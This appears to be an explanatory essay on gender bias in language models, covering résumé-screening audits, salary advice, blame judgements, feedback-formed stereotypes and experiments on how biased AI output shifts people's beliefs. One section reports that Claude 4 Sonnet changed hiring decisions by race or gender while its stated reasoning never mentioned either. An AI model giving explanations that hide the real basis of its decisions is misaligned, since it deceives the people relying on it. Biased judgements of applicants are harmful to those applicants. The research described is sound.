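Companies publish results from some of the bias tests they run in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on BBQ. This test can show that a new model guesses more often on ambiguous questions, but when models get nearly all of those questions right, as GPT-4 already did, it can't distinguish a good model from a slightly better one.

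Developers have also tested models in situations closer to real use. In 2023 Anthropic published a set of 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer, in which only the person's age, gender or race changes. In 2024 OpenAI compared ChatGPT's replies to users with typically male and female names. It reported that fewer than 1% of the differences it found reflected a harmful stereotype, and that post-training had reduced such stereotypes.

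These tests measure how a model treats a user or an applicant. A model could pass all of them and still make every carpenter in its stories a man, or give the women less varied lives. To catch that, developers would have to count characters by occupation and compare the stories themselves, preferably after each stage of training, while they can still change the stage responsible. The cost is modest, since Gadhia and colleagues ran each version of OLMo 3 on a single gaming graphics card.

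## 2023 to 2026: language models that judge men and women

A model that gives Julia the wedding workshop might still judge Anna's job application fairly. An employer can now paste a résumé into a general chatbot and ask whether to interview the applicant, so since 2023 researchers have used paired tests to check for bias in such judgments. Unlike Amazon's recruiting model, a chatbot needs no training on the employer's past applicants. In most published tests, chatbots have slightly favoured women. Language models have also blamed men more than women for the same bad behaviour, but they have estimated higher salaries for men.

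### A paired test with 1,000 résumés

Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 résumés, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The model recommends 300 of the men and 330 of the women for interview, a gap of three percentage points. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher needs only the split pairs, in which the model recommended one version and rejected the other. If the name made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a standard formula for this, McNemar's test:

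χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model recommended only the man, and c is the number in which it recommended only the woman. The table compares two invented models with the same three-point gap.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends both versions | 280 | 15 |
| Recommends only the man (b) | 20 | 285 |
| Recommends only the woman (c) | 50 | 315 |
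| Rejects both versions | 650 | 385 |
| χ² | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Probability of a split this uneven by chance | 0.05% | 24% |

The steady model rarely changes its answer, but when it does, the woman usually benefits. The erratic model changes its answer for 600 of the 1,000 résumés, so a lead of 30 could easily be due to chance.

The men's rate is 91% of the women's, so an auditor applying the four-fifths guideline from US discrimination law would not flag either model. The paired test can detect a much smaller effect because the two applicants are identical apart from the name.

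Comparing men's and women's scores can also miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tested each résumé without a name. Compared with no name, a name of either gender lowered an underqualified applicant's score from one Gemini model and raised a well-qualified applicant's score from a Claude model.

### Résumé studies that point in different directions

Résumés with men's names did better in an early study of embedding models, which turn a document into a vector instead of writing an answer. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three of these models. They put first names at the top of 554 résumés and counted the résumés closest to a job description as selected.

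Women's names had a significant advantage in only 11.1% of the tests, which fits three of 27 (nine occupations in each of three models). This percentage doesn't measure women's share of the places or the size of the differences. Any general advantage for men didn't extend to Black men. Other groups did better than Black men in up to 100% of the tests, while the models selected white men and white women at fairly similar rates.

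Chat models have mostly favoured women. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications, including video interview transcripts, from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random.

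Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models had to pick the better candidate, then choose again with the names swapped. Gao and colleagues used real job postings and asked models for a yes or no on one applicant at a time.

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
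|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match résumés to a job | Women ahead in 11.1% of tests |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 chat models | Score from 1 to 5 | Women moderately ahead |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | Women ahead by 0.45 points |
| Rozado | 22 chat models | Choose one of two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 chat models | Yes or no | From men ahead by 1.9 percentage points to women ahead by 5.8 |

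GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of 0.45 on a scale of 100 could mean that nine women in every hundred scored five points more than a comparable man, which would lift some of them above a cut-off. About 35% of all applicants scored 80 or more. Compared with similar white men, white women were 1.4 percentage points more likely to reach that score, Black women were 1.7 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

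Black men's low scores also inflate women's average lead. If Black men had scored as well as white men, the lead would have been 0.30 points instead of 0.45.

Other studies found no such penalty. The models that Gaebler and colleagues tested generally gave Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher scores than white ones. In the study by Gao and colleagues, models that favoured women also tended to favour Black applicants.

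### Why the direction changes

The kind of model probably explains part of the disagreement. An embedding model measures how similar two texts are, and the applicant's name is part of the text. If men's names lie slightly closer to the language of job descriptions, as they did to career words in the older word vectors, men will rank higher. A name also matters more in a short document, and Wilson and Caliskan found more biased outcomes when they shortened the résumés. Their race results also depended on how they matched names by frequency, so some of the bias may reflect how often a name appeared in the model's training data.

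Results can conflict even for the same model. GPT-3.5 favoured women in studies by An and colleagues and by Gaebler and colleagues, but it was the only model that significantly favoured men in the study by Gao and colleagues. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two more studies that used the same version of GPT-3.5 to screen résumés, one of which found extensive gender bias while the other found none. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training after 2023 reversed the direction of the bias. That is possible, but GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 they tested, and its bias towards men did not appear in every task.

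Rozado provides the best evidence that the task matters, because he gave the same models two tasks with the same CVs. When the models scored each CV separately, women scored only negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. When the models had to choose between candidates, all 22 favoured women. As with Julia and Ben's workshops, a slight leaning can decide the result when a model has to choose.

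The order of the CVs, though irrelevant to merit, also affected the models' choices. They chose the first CV in the prompt 63.5% of the time, an advantage about twice as large as the one women had. Rozado's CVs were written by models and were close in quality. A name would presumably matter less if one candidate were clearly better.

Gao and colleagues argue that a screening program fails the test of equal treatment whichever group it favours, and they reject the idea that a small advantage for women is a welcome counterweight to discrimination by people. The advantage is also poorly targeted, because it follows old stereotypes about which jobs suit women. In Rozado's results, it tended to be larger in occupations where women already hold more of the jobs (a correlation of 0.48), and carpentry was the only occupation without a significant preference for women.

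*JobFair* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of gender bias in how models judge job applicants. With statistical bias, a model uses gender to make up for missing information about an applicant, so the bias should shrink as the résumé gets longer. Taste-based bias remains however much information the model has. Seven of the ten models tested had significant gender gaps. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), these gaps hardly changed when the researchers altered the content of the résumés, which fits taste-based bias better than statistical bias.

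### Realistic prompts and hidden reasons

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that details about the employer can bring back a bias that seemed to have gone. They tested several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate reduced the gender and racial gaps to almost nothing. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps always favoured women and Black candidates, though the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

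The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks edited one company's description to remove praise of diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour these groups.

An employer could not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases. An explanation can cite lack of experience as the reason for rejecting one applicant even when the same experience was enough for another.

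Karvonen and Marks had more success with a repair inside the model. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues with word vectors, they looked for a direction that separates men from women, this time in the internal numbers a model produces as it reads. They then changed those numbers, v, as follows:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u is the gender direction, with length one, and b is the midpoint between the averages for men and women along it. If the averages are 3 for men and −1 for women, b is 1, and every applicant's value is set to 1. The word-vector repair used 0, but setting the value to 0 seriously damaged some models.

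The repair, which covered race as well, reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network, which is somewhat reassuring because the word-vector repair failed to deal with proxies. The researchers did not test a similar clue to gender, such as attendance at a women's college. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which an employer using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

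### How much post-training contributes

Developers' efforts to remove prejudice against women may explain why the models favour them. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested this by comparing ten open models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. Post-training made the models about 1.1 percentage points more likely on average to choose a woman, but much of this increase came from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without it, the average increase was 0.5 points.

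So post-training seems to add to the preference in some models without being its main source. Its effect on age preference was larger and more consistent. It made the models 3.6 points less likely to choose an older applicant, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction.

Post-training also made the models agree more. At least nine of the ten models preferred the competing applicant in 5.6% of cases before post-training and in 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase probably came from the models becoming better at matching skills to jobs. But if many employers use similar models, an applicant whom one model rates lower is less likely to get a different result elsewhere.

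### Higher salaries for men, milder descriptions of women's needs

Language models have favored women for interviews but estimated higher salaries for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. They gave each résumé 12 identities, combining two genders with six racial or ethnic groups, and told the models to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In both roles, all five models gave men higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Men also had higher estimates in every racial or ethnic group.

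The résumés differed in wording as well as gender. The men's used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. Keita and colleagues separated the two influences in a smaller experiment with four of the models. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. When the wording was identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised it in three of the four models when they acted as recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts.

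Women's lower average pay could justify the estimates as predictions but not as advice on how much to request, because a woman who follows the advice may end up with the lower salary that the model predicted. In 2025, Sorokovikova and colleagues compared bias across three tasks. According to a summary by Keita and colleagues, bias was negligible in answers to benchmark questions and most pronounced in advice on negotiating a salary. In one widely reported example, OpenAI's o3 advised a man to ask for $400,000 and a woman with the same profile to ask for $280,000. A single pair of answers can't show how large the usual gap is. Applicants may not notice such a gap, since few would ask the question twice under different names.

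Models can also understate a woman's needs when they summarise records about her. In a study published in 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the care records of 617 people in England, swapped the gender in each, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. From notes that differed only in gender, it could describe a man as having a complex medical history and a woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

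Each of Gemma's summaries might be defensible on its own, much as Google's image labels for congresswomen were mostly correct. The harm would come if a council used the summaries to decide who gets help. Rickman did not measure care decisions, so it is unknown whether women would have received fewer hours of care.

### Blame in personal conflicts

Men were at a disadvantage when models judged bad behaviour. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has treated someone badly and asks for advice. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has diverted money meant for the bees' winter sugar. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered both.

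In conflicts between couples, the models put the full blame on male narrators 23 percentage points more often than on female ones. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90% of the men and 68% of the women. Answers to men contained about three more condemning words on average, while answers to women offered more sympathy and more possible reasons for their behavior. In public conflicts, such as those over taking credit for a colleague's work, the gap in full blame was only six points.

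Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers, although it was also one of the models being tested. Si and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, and the gap was in the same direction in 97.5% of the comparisons. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrators' genders, and they mostly agreed with the original scores.

In the couples' conflicts, changing the narrator from a woman to a man also changes the partner from a man to a woman. The gap could therefore mean that the models are harsher towards men, more protective of women, or both. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point and describes a later study that varied the two genders separately in 11,270 Reddit disputes. Gender changed only a minority of the verdicts, presumably because most of the disputes had a fairly clear answer. Across the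 four models tested, the odds of blaming the person under judgement fell by 9% to 52% if that person was a woman, and rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2 if the other person was a woman. Protection of women therefore seems to be the larger effect, though the public conflicts, where the other person had no stated gender, suggest that the narrator's gender matters too.

Because men are stronger on average, the same act may be more threatening when a man does it to a woman. That might explain why the gap in how serious the models rated the behaviour was widest for minor violence. It doesn't explain why the gap in full blame was wider for invading a partner's privacy (26 points) than for minor violence (19 points).

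The pattern resembles Fulgu and Capraro's finding that GPT-4 objected more to harming women than to harming men, and it may be unflattering to women. If a model attributes a woman's misconduct to her insecurity but holds a man fully responsible for his, it treats her as less in control of her actions. That is close to the old contrast between agentic men and communal women.

### Stereotypes formed from feedback

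All of these biases could have come from training text or from developers' corrections. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested whether a model can also form a stereotype that comes from neither source. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes their experiment, a hiring game that people had played in an earlier study. Fifteen models assigned candidates to jobs and learned after each decision whether the hire had succeeded. The candidates belonged to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, which were all equally likely to succeed in every job.

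The models began to steer particular groups into particular jobs, and did so more strongly than people had. OpenAI's o3 separated the groups the most. Within a model family, newer and larger models with better reasoning tended to be more biased.

Good reasoning can have this effect. Suppose every candidate, Tufa or Aima, has a 50% chance of succeeding as a doctor. A model hires a Tufa doctor, who fails, and then an Aima doctor, who succeeds. The success rate is now 0% for Tufa doctors and 100% for Aima doctors, so the model hires another Aima. After ten Aima doctors, five of whom succeed, the Aima rate is 50% and the Tufa rate is still 0%. The model therefore keeps hiring Aima doctors and never collects the data on Tufa doctors that would show the first failure was bad luck.

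The mistake is to keep using the option that has worked best so far without exploring the others enough. A weaker model that chooses more randomly will sometimes hire a Tufa and so correct its record.

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports that stereotypes emerged in groups of AI agents as they worked together, even though the researchers identified the agents only by number and the models at first linked none of them with any particular job. When the researchers instead described the agents as people of a certain age, gender and appearance, the models strongly linked them with particular jobs from the start.

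The bias in the hiring game came from a habit the models had learned in training, which was to generalise quickly from a few examples and repeat what had worked. Nobody had written a rule about the Tufa, and no training text could have taught the models what kind of doctors the Tufa make. The feedback reflected early luck rather than any real difference between the groups, and the models' own choices then preserved the effect of that luck. A developer could remove every stereotype about women from a model and still leave this habit in place.

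The experiment used invented groups, and a real résumé contains more information than a group's name, so the effect on women may be weaker. The effect would also require a model that retains the results of its earlier decisions, and a chatbot that reads each résumé in a new conversation does not. An employer that gives a hiring agent such a memory could run a paired test on the first day, find no gap between Anna and Anders, and have a biased system a few months later.

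## 2015 to 2026: experiments on the people who use these systems

A hiring agent that learns from its own results can become biased even if no one around it changes their opinions. But people who say AI perpetuates a hierarchy usually mean that its output changes what people believe or do, and testing that claim requires experiments on people. Several of these experiments use image search, which ranks existing pictures and so raises the same question as image generators.

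### Pictures and beliefs about jobs

Kay, Matuszek and Munson ran such an experiment for *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They asked American crowd workers what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, the same workers looked at search results in which the researchers had changed the share of women, then immediately answered again. On average, the answers followed this formula:

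new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the results

Suppose Anna first guesses that 30% of the people in a job are women. Seeing search results with 10% women would give a second guess of about 32%, and results with 50% women a guess of 35%. Kay and colleagues describe the effect as a shift of about 7%, but a guess would move by seven percentage points only if the results changed from all men to all women. Google's actual results in 2013 were much closer to the real workforce. For a job held equally by men and women, about 45% of the people pictured were women, which by this formula would lower people's estimates by about a third of a percentage point.

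People's first guesses were already fairly accurate, so they had little to learn from the pictures. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) therefore used trades that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The 130 participants saw sets of pictures in which either 90% or 50% of the workers were men. They judged a woman more likely than a man to do the job 31% of the time after the mostly male sets and 58% after the balanced ones. They also chose between a male and a female applicant, and the published test statistics imply that they picked the woman about 39% of the time after the mostly male sets and 64% after the balanced ones.

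These effects are far larger than the one Kay and colleagues measured, probably because the participants had little other information to rely on. But participants had assumed that perukers were men before they saw any pictures, and the mostly male sets hardly changed that. The difference came mainly from the balanced sets, which removed the assumption. Participants also saw both kinds of set, which may have drawn their attention to gender and helped them guess the study's purpose.

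*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment completed by 423 people from a nationally representative American sample. One group searched Google for pictures of 22 occupations, another searched for written descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. All three groups then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero, in either direction, than the text group's, which did not differ significantly from the controls'. A likely reason is that the text indicated gender much less often than the pictures did.

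Participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of models as women could pick a picture of a woman. The close match between people's pictures and their ratings is therefore weak evidence that the pictures influenced the ratings. The 0.06 difference doesn't have this problem, because the participants who searched for pictures were chosen at random.

In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were always a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Participants then saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. The pictures appeared three at a time for a second and a half. Participants then repeated the task.

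Participants chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. Much of this shift concerned gender, since the combined share of the three groups of women fell from 46.3% to 41.6%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, women's share rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.2%. The experiment had only 100 participants, including the controls, but Glickman and Sharot report that a follow-up with a slightly different task gave the same result.

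Most of these measurements were taken right after participants saw the pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants an Implicit Association Test immediately and again three days later. In the later test, only the group that had searched for pictures still associated men with science significantly more strongly than the control group did. The researchers call these results suggestive, partly because scores on this test were less stable across their studies than participants' ratings. The evidence that the effect lasts even three days is therefore weak, and none of these experiments measured an effect that lasted months.

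### Advice about job applicants

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow biased AI advice when choosing job applicants to interview. In the experiment, 528 Americans had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people. Two of the applicants were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. All the résumés in the main comparison had men's names, so the experiment doesn't test whether people follow advice biased by gender.

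For high-status jobs, participants without advice chose more white than non-white applicants 49% of the time. When simulated AI advice favoured white applicants in 74% of cases, participants did so in 75%. That share rose to 90% when the advice always favoured white applicants and fell to 9% when it never did. The advice influenced even people who rated it as poor.

The 90% figure comes from completely one-sided advice, which the researchers invented to find the limits of the effect. They based only the 74% figure on tests of real models. The four qualified applicants were also about equally good, and anyone who rejected the unqualified one had to favour one side by two to one. Even slight trust in the advice can therefore decide the result. If people copied chatbots' usual slight preference for women as closely as they copied this advice, the effect would be much smaller.

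Professionals may also give such advice less weight. The EU Policy Lab, a unit of the European Commission, asked about 1,400 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with fair or biased AI advice. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that these professionals largely ignored the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), a later summary, emphasised that they were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, and that the fair system reduced gender bias. Both accounts can be true if the professionals gave only a little weight to AI advice, whether fair or biased. The advice influenced them less than it influenced Wilson and colleagues' participants, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

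The outcome for gender can also depend on the kind of model. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers read eight biographies and picked the four people who had a given occupation, such as surgeon. Half the people in each occupation were women. Workers found 61% of the surgeons without help. A neural network alone found 89% and a simpler program based on word counts found 82%, but workers did better with the simpler program's advice (74%) than with the neural network's (68%).

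Some models reduced gender bias in the decisions people made with them, and others increased it. Peng and colleagues link this difference to how closely people followed each model. An employer that tests only the model therefore can't predict how biased its recruiters will be when they use it.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Language models can also supply the words one person uses to describe another. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 university students write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduate was either a man or a woman, with the same biography in both cases. Some students had no assistant. The others used a Llama model instructed either to consider only the graduate's experience and skills or to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers.

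A classifier then counted "agentic" sentences, which describe someone as independent or focused on goals. The last column gives the share of essays that recommended a job in which more than 60% of American workers have the graduate's gender.

| Assistant | Agentic sentences about men | Agentic sentences about women | Stereotypical career |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral | 68% | 64% | 39% |
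| Biased | 72% | 48% | 71% |

The biased assistant changed the essays about women much more than those about men. None of the 42 students who used it reported anything unusual about its suggestions.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that the students may have unknowingly internalised the stereotypes. The essays can't show this, because a student who accepts the assistant's career suggestion may just want to finish the task. The researchers would have needed a second essay, written without the assistant, to find out whether beliefs had changed. There is some reason to expect a change, though. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes on social issues, often without their noticing.

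The instructions also probably made the assistant more biased than an ordinary chatbot. With the neutral instructions, the gap between men and women was smaller than with no assistant, although the difference in stereotypical careers was too small to rule out chance. The neutral assistant also favored male-dominated jobs. Students who used it recommended them in about 60% of essays, whether the graduate was a man or a woman. The measure doesn't count these jobs as stereotypical when the graduate is a woman.

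Removing bias from a model's word suggestions may not be enough to remove it from what people write. According to Hossain and colleagues, Baumler and Daumé found in 2026 that people writing stories still tended towards stereotypes even when the model suggested words that went against those stereotypes.

### From output to belief to new data

Critics often describe these effects as parts of a loop in which biased output changes people, who then produce biased data for the next model. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than the later ones.

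| Step | Status for gender |
|---|---|
| Models learn norms from people's text and pictures | Shown |
| Their output repeats or exaggerates those norms | Shown for many models, though some overcorrect |
| The output changes people's judgements | Shown, mostly within a single session |
| The change lasts and affects what people write, publish and decide | Partly shown while people are using a system; lasting change is inferred |
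| This material and the models' own output make later training data more skewed | Inferred |
| The next model is more biased as a result | Inferred |

Glickman and Sharot tested most of such a loop, but with facial expressions instead of gender. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and answered "sad" 53% of the time when the right figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as more sad 65% of the time. A new group of 50 people answered "sad" about half the time on their own. Their rate rose to 61% by the last block of trials with the network, even though they gave each answer before seeing the network's. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow.

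The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers gave it accurate labels with the same slight bias towards "sad", it learned the bias without exaggerating it. The vision models that labelled half-hidden cooks as women had made a similar safe guess. The experiment ended before a second network could learn from the new group's answers, so it did not complete the loop.

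For gender, the best-supported claim about the later steps is that people add to the skew when they choose pictures. Kay and colleagues asked participants to choose a picture to illustrate a job in a business presentation, and the participants preferred pictures that matched the job's majority gender. So even if a generator offers two pictures of male engineers and two of female engineers, the ones people put on the web may be mostly of men.

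Much model output has also reached the web, including an estimated 15 billion AI-generated images cited by Glickman and Sharot. That estimate doesn't show how the images changed the balance of men and women in later training data. The change between the two OLMo base models, from too few women to too many, could come partly from chatbot text in the newer training data, but also from differences in the prompts. This is weak evidence that model output has shifted the gender balance of training data, and no evidence that it has made the shortage of women worse.

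Nor would a loop necessarily get worse for ever. Suppose that women are 30% of the engineers in everything people write, and that a model exaggerates the distance from one half by a factor of 1.5, so that women are 20% of the engineers in its output. If a fifth of the next model's training data comes from this model, women's share of the engineers in that data is:

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

Women make up 17% of the engineers the next model produces, and about 16% for the model after that. The figures hardly change afterward because people still write most of the data. With this amount of exaggeration, the bias would keep growing only if models wrote more than two-thirds of the data, or if people's own writing changed too. It therefore matters whether the effects on beliefs last, since lasting effects could change what people write. By the same arithmetic, if developers trained the first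 model to make half its engineers women, women's share of the next data would rise to 34%.

### Small effects and corrected systems

Sceptics can reasonably object that a shift of a few points after an hour in an experiment says little about society. Kay and colleagues reply with cultivation theory, the idea that years of television shape what viewers believe about the world, and Vlasceanu and Amodio also expect the effects of repeated exposure to add up. They might, but the effect of one search could also fade before the next. Someone who has already seen thousands of pictures of male engineers may learn little from one more, and also meets real engineers. Only an experiment lasting months could settle whether the effects add up.

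Some experiments also used stronger bias than people normally see. Vlasceanu and Amodio took their 90% figure from real searches for "person" in countries such as Hungary and Turkey, but applied it to trades for which Google might have shown a different mix. Rohrbach et al. (2026) audited political image searches in several countries and found that women consistently appeared less often than men, but they describe their evidence that women are underrepresented as mixed. Experiments with extreme sets of images can show that people respond to the share of women they see, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to milder sets.

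If people respond to what they see, a corrected system can also change their beliefs. When Vlasceanu and Amodio showed people sets of images in which 70% of the workers were women, participants came to think of the trade as female and expected employers to hire women for it. A chatbot that writes mostly about female engineers could also lead readers to overestimate how many there are. That might encourage a girl choosing a career, but it might also lead a manager to see no need to recruit more women.
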